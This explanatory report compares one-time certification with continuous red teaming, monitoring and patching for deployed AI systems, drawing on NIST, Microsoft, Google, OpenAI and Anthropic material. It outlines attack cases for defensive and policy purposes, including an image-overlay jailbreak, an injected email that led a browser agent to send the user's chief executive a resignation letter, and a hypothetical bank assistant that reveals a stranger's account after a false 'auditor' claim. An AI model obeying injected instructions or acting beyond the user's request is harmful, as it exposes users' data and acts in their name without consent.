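# Continuous Monitoring and Patching versus One-Time Certification for Securing Deployed AI Systems

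## Attacks on deployed AI systems and two ways to secure against them

One-time certification and continuous monitoring and patching are two ways to decide whether a deployed AI system is secure enough to rely on. Under one-time certification, someone tests the system for a fixed period before release and then decides whether it may go into service, with no duty to test it again. Under continuous monitoring and patching, the operator keeps attacking its own system after release, watches how people use it, repairs the weaknesses that turn up and prepares to recover when an attack succeeds. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, endorsed the second approach in June 2026. People disagree over the two because attackers keep working after release, while buyers and regulators need a decision at some point.

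### The parts of a deployed system

Most deployed AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it first on huge amounts of text and then on examples of good conduct, which include refusing harmful requests. Hardly anyone uses a model on its own, though. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an "agent" (a model that chooses its own steps and tools to finish a task) into the model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness holds the instructions and limits the model works under. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses, the harness might require the agent to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense software. Without them, it can read a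 receipt but cannot file it. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and websites the agent can reach.

Security also depends on filters and accounts. Filters, often separate models, check inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. Accounts tie requests to a person, so the operator can limit or ban that person. The operator also usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types.

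These parts rarely all belong to one organisation. A developer trains the model, a deployer such as a bank builds a service around it, and other firms supply tools.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gives the model an input that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025) divides handmade jailbreaks into two groups. Some create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a code or a less common language.

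In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe a model they tested at Microsoft that accepts both images and text. It usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when they laid the instructions over a picture. They also found that simple attacks like this often work as well as attacks that need heavy computation and full access to the model. Some jailbreaks are universal, meaning that one reusable input works on most harmful requests in a domain, and some carry over from one model to another.

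An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without being a user of the system, by hiding instructions in material that the system will read. The user is often the victim. For example, an email might include an instruction for the user's assistant to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct" for a user's own attempt to override the system prompt.

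Prompt injection works because the system prompt, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of text. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as commands to a database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees that the attacks look alike but considers the comparison dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection by enforcing the database's separation between commands and data, but a language model has no such separation to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit what a deceived system can do. For example, he recommends that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level.

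The damage an injection does therefore depends heavily on the parts around the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, identifies three features that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant normally has all three. If it can write only to approved addresses, the hidden line in the stranger's email can do much less damage.

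### Patching and monitoring each part

An organisation can commission red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before attackers do. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish this from benchmarking, which puts the same fixed set of questions to many models. Benchmarking makes models easy to compare but covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new harms. The organisation usually then applies a patch, a change to the deployed system that closes a known weakness. Repeated rounds of red teaming and patching make up a break-fix cycle, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

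A patch in ordinary software is usually new code, but a patch to a deployed AI system can mean quite different things, depending on which part needs fixing and who controls that part.

| Part | Possible patch | Who can make it | What monitoring can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining to refuse an attack, or to rank the operator's instructions above a stranger's | Developer | Outputs; internal workings only with the developer's access |
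| Instructions and harness | New wording; a human confirmation before risky steps | Deployer or harness supplier | The sequence of steps the system took |
| Filters | Retraining on newly found attacks | Developer or deployer | Blocked inputs and outputs |
| Tools | Narrower permissions, or removal of the tool | Deployer or tool supplier; users, for permissions they granted | Each call, including failed ones |
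| Accounts | A ban, a query limit or an identity check | Whoever runs the service | Repeated attempts from one account |

A deployer that rents its model cannot retrain it. It can wait for the developer to fix the model or patch a part of the system it controls, and the second option is sometimes better. The Frontier Model Forum separates probabilistic controls, such as filters, which lower an attacker's success rate, from deterministic ones, such as a limit on which files the system can open. Even if an attacker's wording gets past a filter, the system still cannot open a file it has no permission to open. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

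The harness is a natural place for monitoring because an agent's actions pass through it. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. An attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

Such records miss a good deal, so a log that shows no sign of an attack is weak evidence that none has happened. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the difficulties, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. Developers often do not know how people use their models unless deployers tell them, and deployers may be unable to do so because logs contain personal data or because they have promised customers confidentiality. In a large system, the logs are also scattered across many machines.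 Even a complete log shows only what a user typed, so the user's intention has to be guessed. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a malicious instruction can stay in an agent's memory and affect the agent's actions long after the original source has gone.

### What a certificate contains

A security certificate needs a defined system, a list of threats, test evidence, a decision and a date. The system must be defined because buyers can learn little about a version with new tools from a test of another version. The list of threats limits what the certificate covers, since a system tested only against jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to prompt injection. A test report becomes a certificate when someone with authority decides that the evidence is good enough for a stated use.

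The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out a certification scheme for information technology products generally. An applicant documents the product's intended use and its risks, and evaluators then examine the product's weaknesses at one of five levels taken from the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. The regulation also covers how long a certificate lasts and its review and withdrawal. The scheme is therefore a form of renewable certification, in which approval holds only while stated conditions are met, whereas one-time certification lacks these provisions.

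A certificate's reader should know that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so passing a test once proves little. Suppose a prompt breaks the safeguards once in a hundred tries on average, with each try independent of the rest. A tester who sends it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the power of 20). An attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. NIST also notes that evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that they measure weaknesses at one moment.

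Machine-learning researchers use "certified" in another sense. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the output. A classifier f, which assigns a label to an input x such as a photograph, is certifiably robust at x within a radius r if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than r, including changes that nobody has tried. One technique, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the majority label. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the radius. NIST mentions an adaptation for language models, SmoothLLM, which combines the answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt. It requires extra queries and may reduce quality somewhat.

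This kind of guarantee requires no list of threats and no examiner, and it remains valid as long as the classifier is unchanged. It does not protect against an attacker who switches to a completely different prompt, because the new prompt lies outside the radius. A bank's assistant could hold a security certificate without such a proof.

### A bank's assistant in January and March

In a hypothetical example, a bank rents a model from a developer and turns it into a customer-service assistant. The bank writes the system prompt, installs a filter and supplies two tools, one for looking up accounts and one for freezing cards. Customers must log in to use the assistant. It passes its tests in January and goes into service. In March, a customer tells it that she is an auditor checking the lookup tool and enters a stranger's account number. The assistant shows her the account's balance and latest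 payments.

Under one-time certification, the bank does nearly all its work before January. It specifies the version, lists the threats (surely including a customer trying to see someone else's account), hires testers and sets a pass mark, and an examiner signs the certificate. The bank has no duty under the certificate to do anything in March. The certificate is still accurate, because that version did withstand those attacks on that date, but it was wrong to infer that the assistant would still be secure two months later. The bank will presumably repair the assistant anyway, because of data-protection law or embarrassment. But the repaired assistant is no longer the version that the testers examined, and one-time certification has no rule for that case.

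Under the monitor-and-update model, the bank also does red teaming before January, but less depends on the result. It must also start logging tool calls, decide who will read the alerts, and build a switch that turns off the lookup tool without shutting down the whole service. In March, the bank may learn of the problem from the log, which shows that one customer's session requested another customer's account, or from the woman herself if she is honest. The bank then turns off the tool, searches its records back to January for the same pattern, and tells the affected customers.

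The bank then has to choose a patch. Blocking the word "auditor" would stop this prompt but not one that avoids the word. Retraining the model is up to its developer. The most reliable fix is to make the tool take the account number from the customer's login and ignore any number the model supplies. After patching, the bank reruns its old tests along with the new attack, turns the tool back on, and keeps monitoring for attacks indefinitely.

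Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model which receives both untrusted input and private information will reveal that information. On that advice, the bank should have restricted the lookup tool in the January version under either approach, and a competent examiner might have refused to sign without that restriction. A patch in March also can't retrieve information the assistant has already revealed. If the person who found the prompt had been a thief who sold account data for three weeks before anyone noticed, monitoring would have shortened the harm without preventing it. How much effort she needed to find the prompt also matters a good deal.

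Suppose another customer had asked in February whether the assistant was safe. With a certificate, he would have had a clear answer, but it would have been a month old and no longer reliable. Under the monitor-and-update model, he would have had a current answer but no way to check it, because it depended on the bank's staff, its logs and how quickly it made repairs. What evidence should someone need before relying on such a system, and for how long should that evidence count?

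## The case for continuous testing, monitoring and updating

Supporters of the monitor-and-update model believe that test evidence starts to go out of date on the day a system goes live. They think the bank's customer should care less about what testers found in January than about how hard the bank looks for weaknesses now and how fast it fixes them. Microsoft's AI red team came to this view through practice. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The last of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues drew from them is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

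### Making an attack cost more than it gains

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue against treating AI safety as a purely technical problem. They quote a letter from Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to keep safety ahead of capability through "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs". They would welcome such breakthroughs but don't expect any of them to guarantee safety, because people make mistakes and a sufficiently well-funded attacker can break any system. They therefore adopt the usual aim of cybersecurity, to raise the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain.

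They also support this aim with theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Training a model to refuse makes that prompt harder to find but does not remove it.

A system that can be broken may still not be worth attacking. Suppose each jailbreak attempt costs an attacker c dollars in time and fees and works with probability p, independently of the other attempts. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success costs c/p on average. If a success is worth V dollars, the attack is profitable only when c/p < V. At $2 an attempt and $1,000 for a success, it is profitable as long as more than one attempt in 500 works. A patch that cuts the success rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raises the average cost of a success from $200 to $2,000, so the attack loses money. Narrowing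 a tool's permissions lowers V, and banning accounts after a few failures raises c. The calculation changes for a universal jailbreak, because the attacker pays to find it once and can then use it or sell it many times.

Besides this economic reasoning, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles and regulation. They suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue in parallel, may do more than a single round of red teaming, since a fix can introduce a new risk. Regulation can make attacks harder by holding a whole industry to strict security practices, and it can deter attackers with the threat of punishment. They also note that the rules an AI system has to follow will change as priorities shift. Even a system that obeyed today's rules perfectly and was never attacked would still need updating.

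In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues admitted that most models were still cheap to jailbreak, which they thought explained why real attackers seldom used expensive methods. But they predicted that prompt injection would follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory and sometimes take control. Buffer overflows still exist, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider them largely mitigated since the early 2000s. They credit layered defences and security-first design for this, so even by their account patching is only part of the solution.

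### Vassilev's programme and the "economic equilibrium"

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, reached a similar position using mathematics. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, argued that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev bases his practical advice on the fact that the proof shows a successful prompt exists but not how to find one. An attacker therefore still has to search, and a defender can search too. When the defender finds such a prompt and adds a rule to cover it, prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

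In June 2026 NIST set out the programme that Vassilev bases on this. Red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and the operator continually updates its safeguards against what they find. The operator also prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds.

Vassilev wants to reach a new economic equilibrium in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". In economics, an equilibrium is a state that no party has a reason to leave. While working prompts are easy to find, attackers have a reason to keep trying. If the known and easy prompts all fail, an attacker has to look for a zero-day, and if that search costs enough, most attackers will stay away. The defender must keep spending even then, because new techniques would eventually make the search cheap again. Vassilev accepts that this may be expensive and describes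 the expense as the price of "even partial security".

His standard is conventional software, where finding and using a zero-day has often taken the resources of a nation state. He concedes that AI systems are harder to secure because they accept human language, which gives attackers effectively limitless ways to hide a harmful request. So he is asking defenders of AI systems to match the security of software that accepts a much narrower range of inputs.

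Vassilev and the Microsoft team also differ on how expensive an attack must be. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft compare the attacker's cost with the attacker's gain, while Vassilev mostly compares it with the attacker's budget. If an attack costs $10,000 and yields $2,000, a thief with $50,000 to spend would leave it alone. An intelligence service, or someone with a grudge, might accept the loss, and only a cost above their budget would stop them. NIST does not estimate how high that cost would have to be.

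Leading developers now describe their aims in similar terms. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. For Fable 5, it instead aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company was investing in "rapid response loops to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Fortune, 2025). Both companies have a commercial interest in a standard that a product can meet while it still has weaknesses, so their practices should be examined closely. They have published enough to follow an attack through the whole loop.

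### Discovering, reproducing and ranking an attack

The cycle of testing, monitoring and updating begins with deciding where to look for weaknesses and how much to spend on looking. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google looks for them in Workspace, its suite of office applications. Human red teams simulate attacks on realistic users, and automated systems generate and refine many more. Outside researchers earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, and some get access to unreleased features at live hacking events. Staff also monitor social media, blogs and press releases for publicly disclosed attacks.

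OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, a web browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections against that agent through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version.

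In one attack found this way, a malicious email sat in a user's inbox until the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI also observed attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to test its defences, and it raised its top reward for reported flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

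A failure to discover weaknesses is hard to notice. When testers report no new ones, the operator can't easily tell whether few remain or the testers are looking in the wrong places.

Someone must then establish whether a reported attack is real. At Google, the trust, security and safety teams reproduce each attack, check whether it is already known, classify its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. This matters because some reports are wrong. In June 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained dangerous content. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

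The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real attack because it fails when the staff try it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an ordinary software vulnerability is usually reproducible and easy to explain. When a prompt draws a harmful answer from a model, however, the red team may not know how often it will work again, why it worked or which similar prompts would also work. Automation helps the team estimate how often the prompt works, because a program can send it many times and count the harmful answers.

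Next, the operator ranks the weakness by severity, which determines how quickly anyone will work on it. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. They add the scores to find the level, which they may then raise, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but may not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

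This means a jailbreak's rank depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score 0.

Competent people can also rank the same weakness very differently. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood the order to rest on a jailbreak that was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It considered this far too narrow to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. But Infosecurity Magazine's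 *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that researchers at Amazon had also got the model to supply an exploit in one case. This result is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development among the high-risk uses it expects to block. The company published its draft scale after restoring the service, partly so that developers and governments could discuss such cases in the same terms.

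### Patching, retesting and releasing

Whoever is responsible for fixing a weakness must choose which part of the system to change, and often whether to apply a quick fix before a lasting one. Google can make what Gavish calls "point fixes" faster than it can retrain a model, by editing settings in a central policy engine. These edits might block a specific text pattern or restrict which tools the system may use in sequence. For the slower repair, a system called Simula generates many variants of the new attack. Engineers retrain the filters on some variants and keep others for testing. They also rewrite the instructions for defences built on language models and train Gemini itself to ignore commands hidden in data.

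After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it calls a safety classifier, to block the reported behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. If repeated tries were independent, an attacker would need more than 100 on average, giving defenders who monitor the system many chances to notice. But the figure applies only to the reported technique, and a patch fails at this step if it catches the known wording but misses a close variant. Google's held-back variants test for this failure, at least among variants that Simula can generate.

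Some weaknesses in AI products are ordinary software flaws with standard fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a video-processing service was using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, which let a malicious video file reach internal network resources. The flaw was fixed by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

Before release, someone needs to check that a patch works and that the system is still useful. Google simulates attacks on several Workspace applications, including Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence. Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini without making routine operation less efficient, but gives no figures.

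Anthropic's experience with biology shows how large the side effects can be. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use the model while Anthropic kept working on the filter. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, even if the user only wanted to understand a lab result. Staff then rewrote the filter's rules to exempt harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. They also confirmed that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could serve harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. It was released in August, about two months after launch.

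The company accepts that other patches will have similar drawbacks. When users complained about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined its classifiers against new threats. Anthropic can adjust how many probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, and it set this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The choice of margin is commercial as well as technical, because a filter that annoys enough customers will drive some away.

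Releasing a patch is easier for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for one that must persuade users to install something. OpenAI trained a new version of its Atlas agent against the attacks its automated attacker had found, then released it to all Atlas users. This central control also means that a bad update can reach everyone at once. Fortune reported that Anthropic faced a wave of complaints earlier in 2026 after it quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse. For the new Fable 5 classifier, Anthropic chose to notify users whenever a request was blocked and sent to a weaker model.

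### Watching and recovering

After release, the operator decides which exchanges to inspect, how long to keep them and what should trigger an alarm. Inspecting every exchange closely would take a lot of compute. Anthropic describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But it has to be sensitive, because any attack it misses never reaches the second classifier.

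Investigators can recognise some attacks only later, by comparing many conversations. Anthropic therefore requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, and acknowledges that this policy creates real difficulties with customers. OpenAI uses the real attacks it observes to start another round of testing and updating, in which its staff imitate the attackers' techniques, look for related weaknesses and change the defences.

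When an attack succeeds, people have to decide what to shut down, whom to tell and when to resume. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) divides this work into detection and triage, investigation, mitigation and response, and external reporting. Speed helps only if someone has already prepared a suitably narrow response. The Fable 5 shutdown was an act of legal compliance, but it shows how disruptive turning off a whole model can be, since every customer lost access over one reported technique. Turning off only the bank's lookup tool would disrupt far less.

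A patch cannot undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, so it helps that OpenAI designs its agents to ask the user before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. This protects users only if they read the request, which is presumably why OpenAI also tells them to review such requests carefully.

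### What has to be true for this to work

The loop protects people only if defenders usually find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI argues that a large developer is likely to, because it can see its model's private reasoning, knows its own defences and has enormous computing power. But the developer has to find every weakness an attacker could easily find, since the attacker needs only one. A bank that rents OpenAI's model doesn't fully share these advantages and must rely on OpenAI to search the model for weaknesses.

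Each patch must also make the next attack harder to find. The programme needs the cost of finding a working attack to rise with successive patches until it exceeds the attacker's gain or, for Vassilev, the attacker's budget. The cost may rise quickly if a patch blocks a whole family of prompts, but it will hardly change if the patch blocks one prompt and leaves a thousand equally easy ones. Vassilev remarks that attackers have limitless ways to hide harmful intent, but this doesn't settle which will happen, because attacks could be limitless in number and still very hard to find. New tools and model versions can also lower the cost again.

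Finally, this argument assumes that attackers respond to cost. Those who want money probably do, at least if they can estimate the cost before they start. Those who want revenge, or work for a government, may carry on until the budget runs out. Others will respond by changing targets. If better defences at one bank send a thief to the bank next door, they have protected the first bank without making bank customers as a whole any safer.

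## The case for approval before release

Requiring approval before release is appealing partly because it can hold everyone to the same minimum standard. If every bank had to meet that standard before switching on an AI assistant, a thief would gain less by moving from one bank to another. Supporters of this requirement object to developers releasing a system to the public before finding out what is wrong with it, but they don't usually object to monitoring or patching.

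Supporters of approval before release have included people who run AI companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing the most capable models in the United States, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND among the public supporters. It also cites a framework that senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). But three months later, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

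### How a gate would work

*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The plan borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A manufacturer proposes a design and agrees with the FAA on a set of tests, including ground tests under heavy loads and flights in a wide range of conditions. The FAA checks the results and then allows the firm to build and sell the design.

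In the AI version, a developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. To get permission, the developer would describe the model, estimate how capable it would become and agree to security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating how the developer may release it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

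The requirements define which threats to test, and each experiment needs a pass mark. For example, a requirement might be that a certain kind of jailbreak attempt succeeds at most once in 1,000 tries. If the tries are independent, testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to claim with 95% confidence that the system passes. Even then, the claim covers only attempts like theirs, and an attacker may find a more effective method.

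Independent testing in aviation and medicine is not fully independent, because firms help run the experiments on their own products. The regulator provides most of the independence by deciding what a firm must show and checking whether it has done so. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have six to ten months to examine a new drug application and can investigate the firm's claims during that time.

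Safety engineers also want a safety case, which explains how the evidence fits together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Test scores alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to argue that the tests cover the dangers that matter. Engineers in older industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system, so a regulator who reads one only on the day of release is using only part of the method.

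### Harm that arrives before the patch

In the summer of 1937, Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, then 633 crates were shipped. Nobody tested whether the drug was poisonous until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic ingredient of antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered every remaining gallon, but by then more than 100 people had died. *Certified Safe* opens with this case, which supports approval before release because the recall worked and faster monitoring would still have saved only some of the patients, while a toxicity test before sale would have saved them all.

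Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. It strengthened the rules in 1962 after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had rejected the application to sell the drug in the United States.

The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the theft of a model. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are in effect a single computer file. A thief who copies the file can use the model as if he had trained it himself, and the developer cannot patch his copy. Approval at public release would come too late to prevent this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, also points out that developers often use a model internally and try it on a small scale before they release it widely. It therefore considers licences for development as well as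 deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing in such controls. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance, as launch companies already do for rockets.

A rough calculation shows when this argument is strong. Let p be the chance that a system has a grave flaw, q the chance that the tests catch it, and H the harm, in dollars, that the flaw would do before anyone could patch it. On average, requiring approval before release prevents p × q × H in harm. If p is 1%, q is 50% and H is $10 billion, approval is worthwhile if testing and delay cost less than $50 million. If H is only $1 million, approval is worth $5,000, which would barely pay for a few days of testing.

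The best reply is that q is close to zero for dangers that nobody has thought of. Massengill did test its product, but for the wrong things, and a gate with a poor threat list would have let the drug through. Delay can also do harm, for example by keeping people on an older version with weaker safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts part of this and would reserve licensing for "the highest-risk AI activities", where other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. Under that proposal, the bank would not need a licence for its assistant, although the developer might need one for the model inside it.

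### Incentives and accountability

A developer that can fix flaws after release has less reason to look for them beforehand. Suppose a repair costs $1 million before launch, because it delays the launch, and $500,000 afterwards, with an even chance that nobody ever finds the flaw. Waiting costs $250,000 on average, so the developer waits while its customers bear the risk. Software engineers have long criticised this habit as "penetrate and patch". *Certified Safe* describes a similar imbalance in frontier AI, where the risks are spread over whole populations while developers and users take most of the rewards. Competition makes the problem worse. The plan cites a *Washington Post* report from July 2024 that OpenAI had pressured its safety team to "speed through" testing to meet a launch date. If release requires approval, a developer earns nothing from a model until the evidence is good enough,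 so a flaw costs it money straight away.

But an approval requirement gives developers little reason to exceed the pass mark, and they may prepare more for the tests than for attackers. Legal liability covers more ground, because a developer that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent even the kinds that no examiner listed. The Senate draft that Stan describes would use both, with a duty of care for AI firms and the power to block a model. Liability is weakest where the possible harm exceeds what the company could ever pay, which is also where supporters most want approval before release.

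Requiring outside approval also makes it clearer who is responsible for a release. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) objects that companies can put AI into hospitals and financial markets with "little more than vendor self-attestation and informal audits". If a developer judges its own evidence, outsiders may never learn what result would have stopped the release. Under an approval scheme, courts and legislators can ask the responsible official why a release was approved or refused. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a scheme would be constitutional in the United States, and would make developers present a safety case for release before they start development. A weaker form of accountability is possible without an approval requirement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules already require companies to explain, in a published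 or official report, their reasons for deploying a model.

The official who approves a model usually knows less about it than the company does. *Certified Safe* presents approval before release as a remedy, since a firm that wants approval has to hand over evidence. But the paper also lists, among the main challenges, writing a complete set of requirements for a model that is ready to deploy and designing reliable experiments to test each one. Until someone has done both, an official who approves a model is partly guessing. The developer can also point to the approval when something goes wrong, which leaves responsibility less clear than before.

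### Depth and comparability

Unlike a monitor, testers working before release can keep the version fixed, examine the model's internal workings, spend a week investigating one suspicion, and provoke dangerous failures without exposing customers to them. A monitor has to judge each exchange quickly and with little computing power, and it can only catch attacks that somebody has tried.

Aviation shows that patient testing can contribute to safety. In August 2024, *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Maintenance, pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to this record. The FAA had also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The count excludes those deaths because foreign airlines operated the planes.

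Testers also run out of time. Twenty people working 40 hours a week for six weeks put in 4,800 hours. If a million people then use the system for one minute a day, they spend nearly 17,000 hours on it every day. Few of them are attackers, but those few may think of attacks that the testers didn't. A company that follows the monitor-and-update model can also test just as deeply before release. Required approval adds a rule that the company must wait for the result and act on it, which matters most when the result is bad and the launch date is close.

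Buyers need a minimum they can compare across products. *AI Deployment Authorisation* argues that without one, insurers cannot price the risk of an AI system and organisations that adopt it face legal uncertainty. It proposes a machine-readable score for each deployment, covering its risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, control and auditability. With this score, the customer who asked in February whether the assistant was safe could have compared his bank with another. An insurer could also charge a low-scoring bank more, giving the bank a reason to improve.

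However, scores can be compared only if all systems take much the same test, and developers and attackers both learn from a test that stays the same. A combined score can also hide a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere. Buyers could compare published scores without regulators requiring approval before release, provided companies could not choose which scores to publish. A compulsory minimum helps most when people, like the bank's customers, will never look up a score and had the system chosen for them.

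### Changes approved in advance

Requiring approval before release can delay patches. If every change to an approved system needs new approval, the bank may have a repair ready for its lookup tool but still have to keep the tool off, or leave customers exposed, while an examiner reviews the repair.

The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI, which manufacturers want to keep improving after approval. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA reviews both together, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

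A plan has three parts. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will develop, test and introduce them. In the impact assessment, it weighs their benefits and risks and says how it will reduce the risks. The protocol matters most for security because it contains the criteria a change must meet. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explained in its summary of an earlier draft for medical devices that the manufacturer must define these criteria in advance and show which apply to each change.

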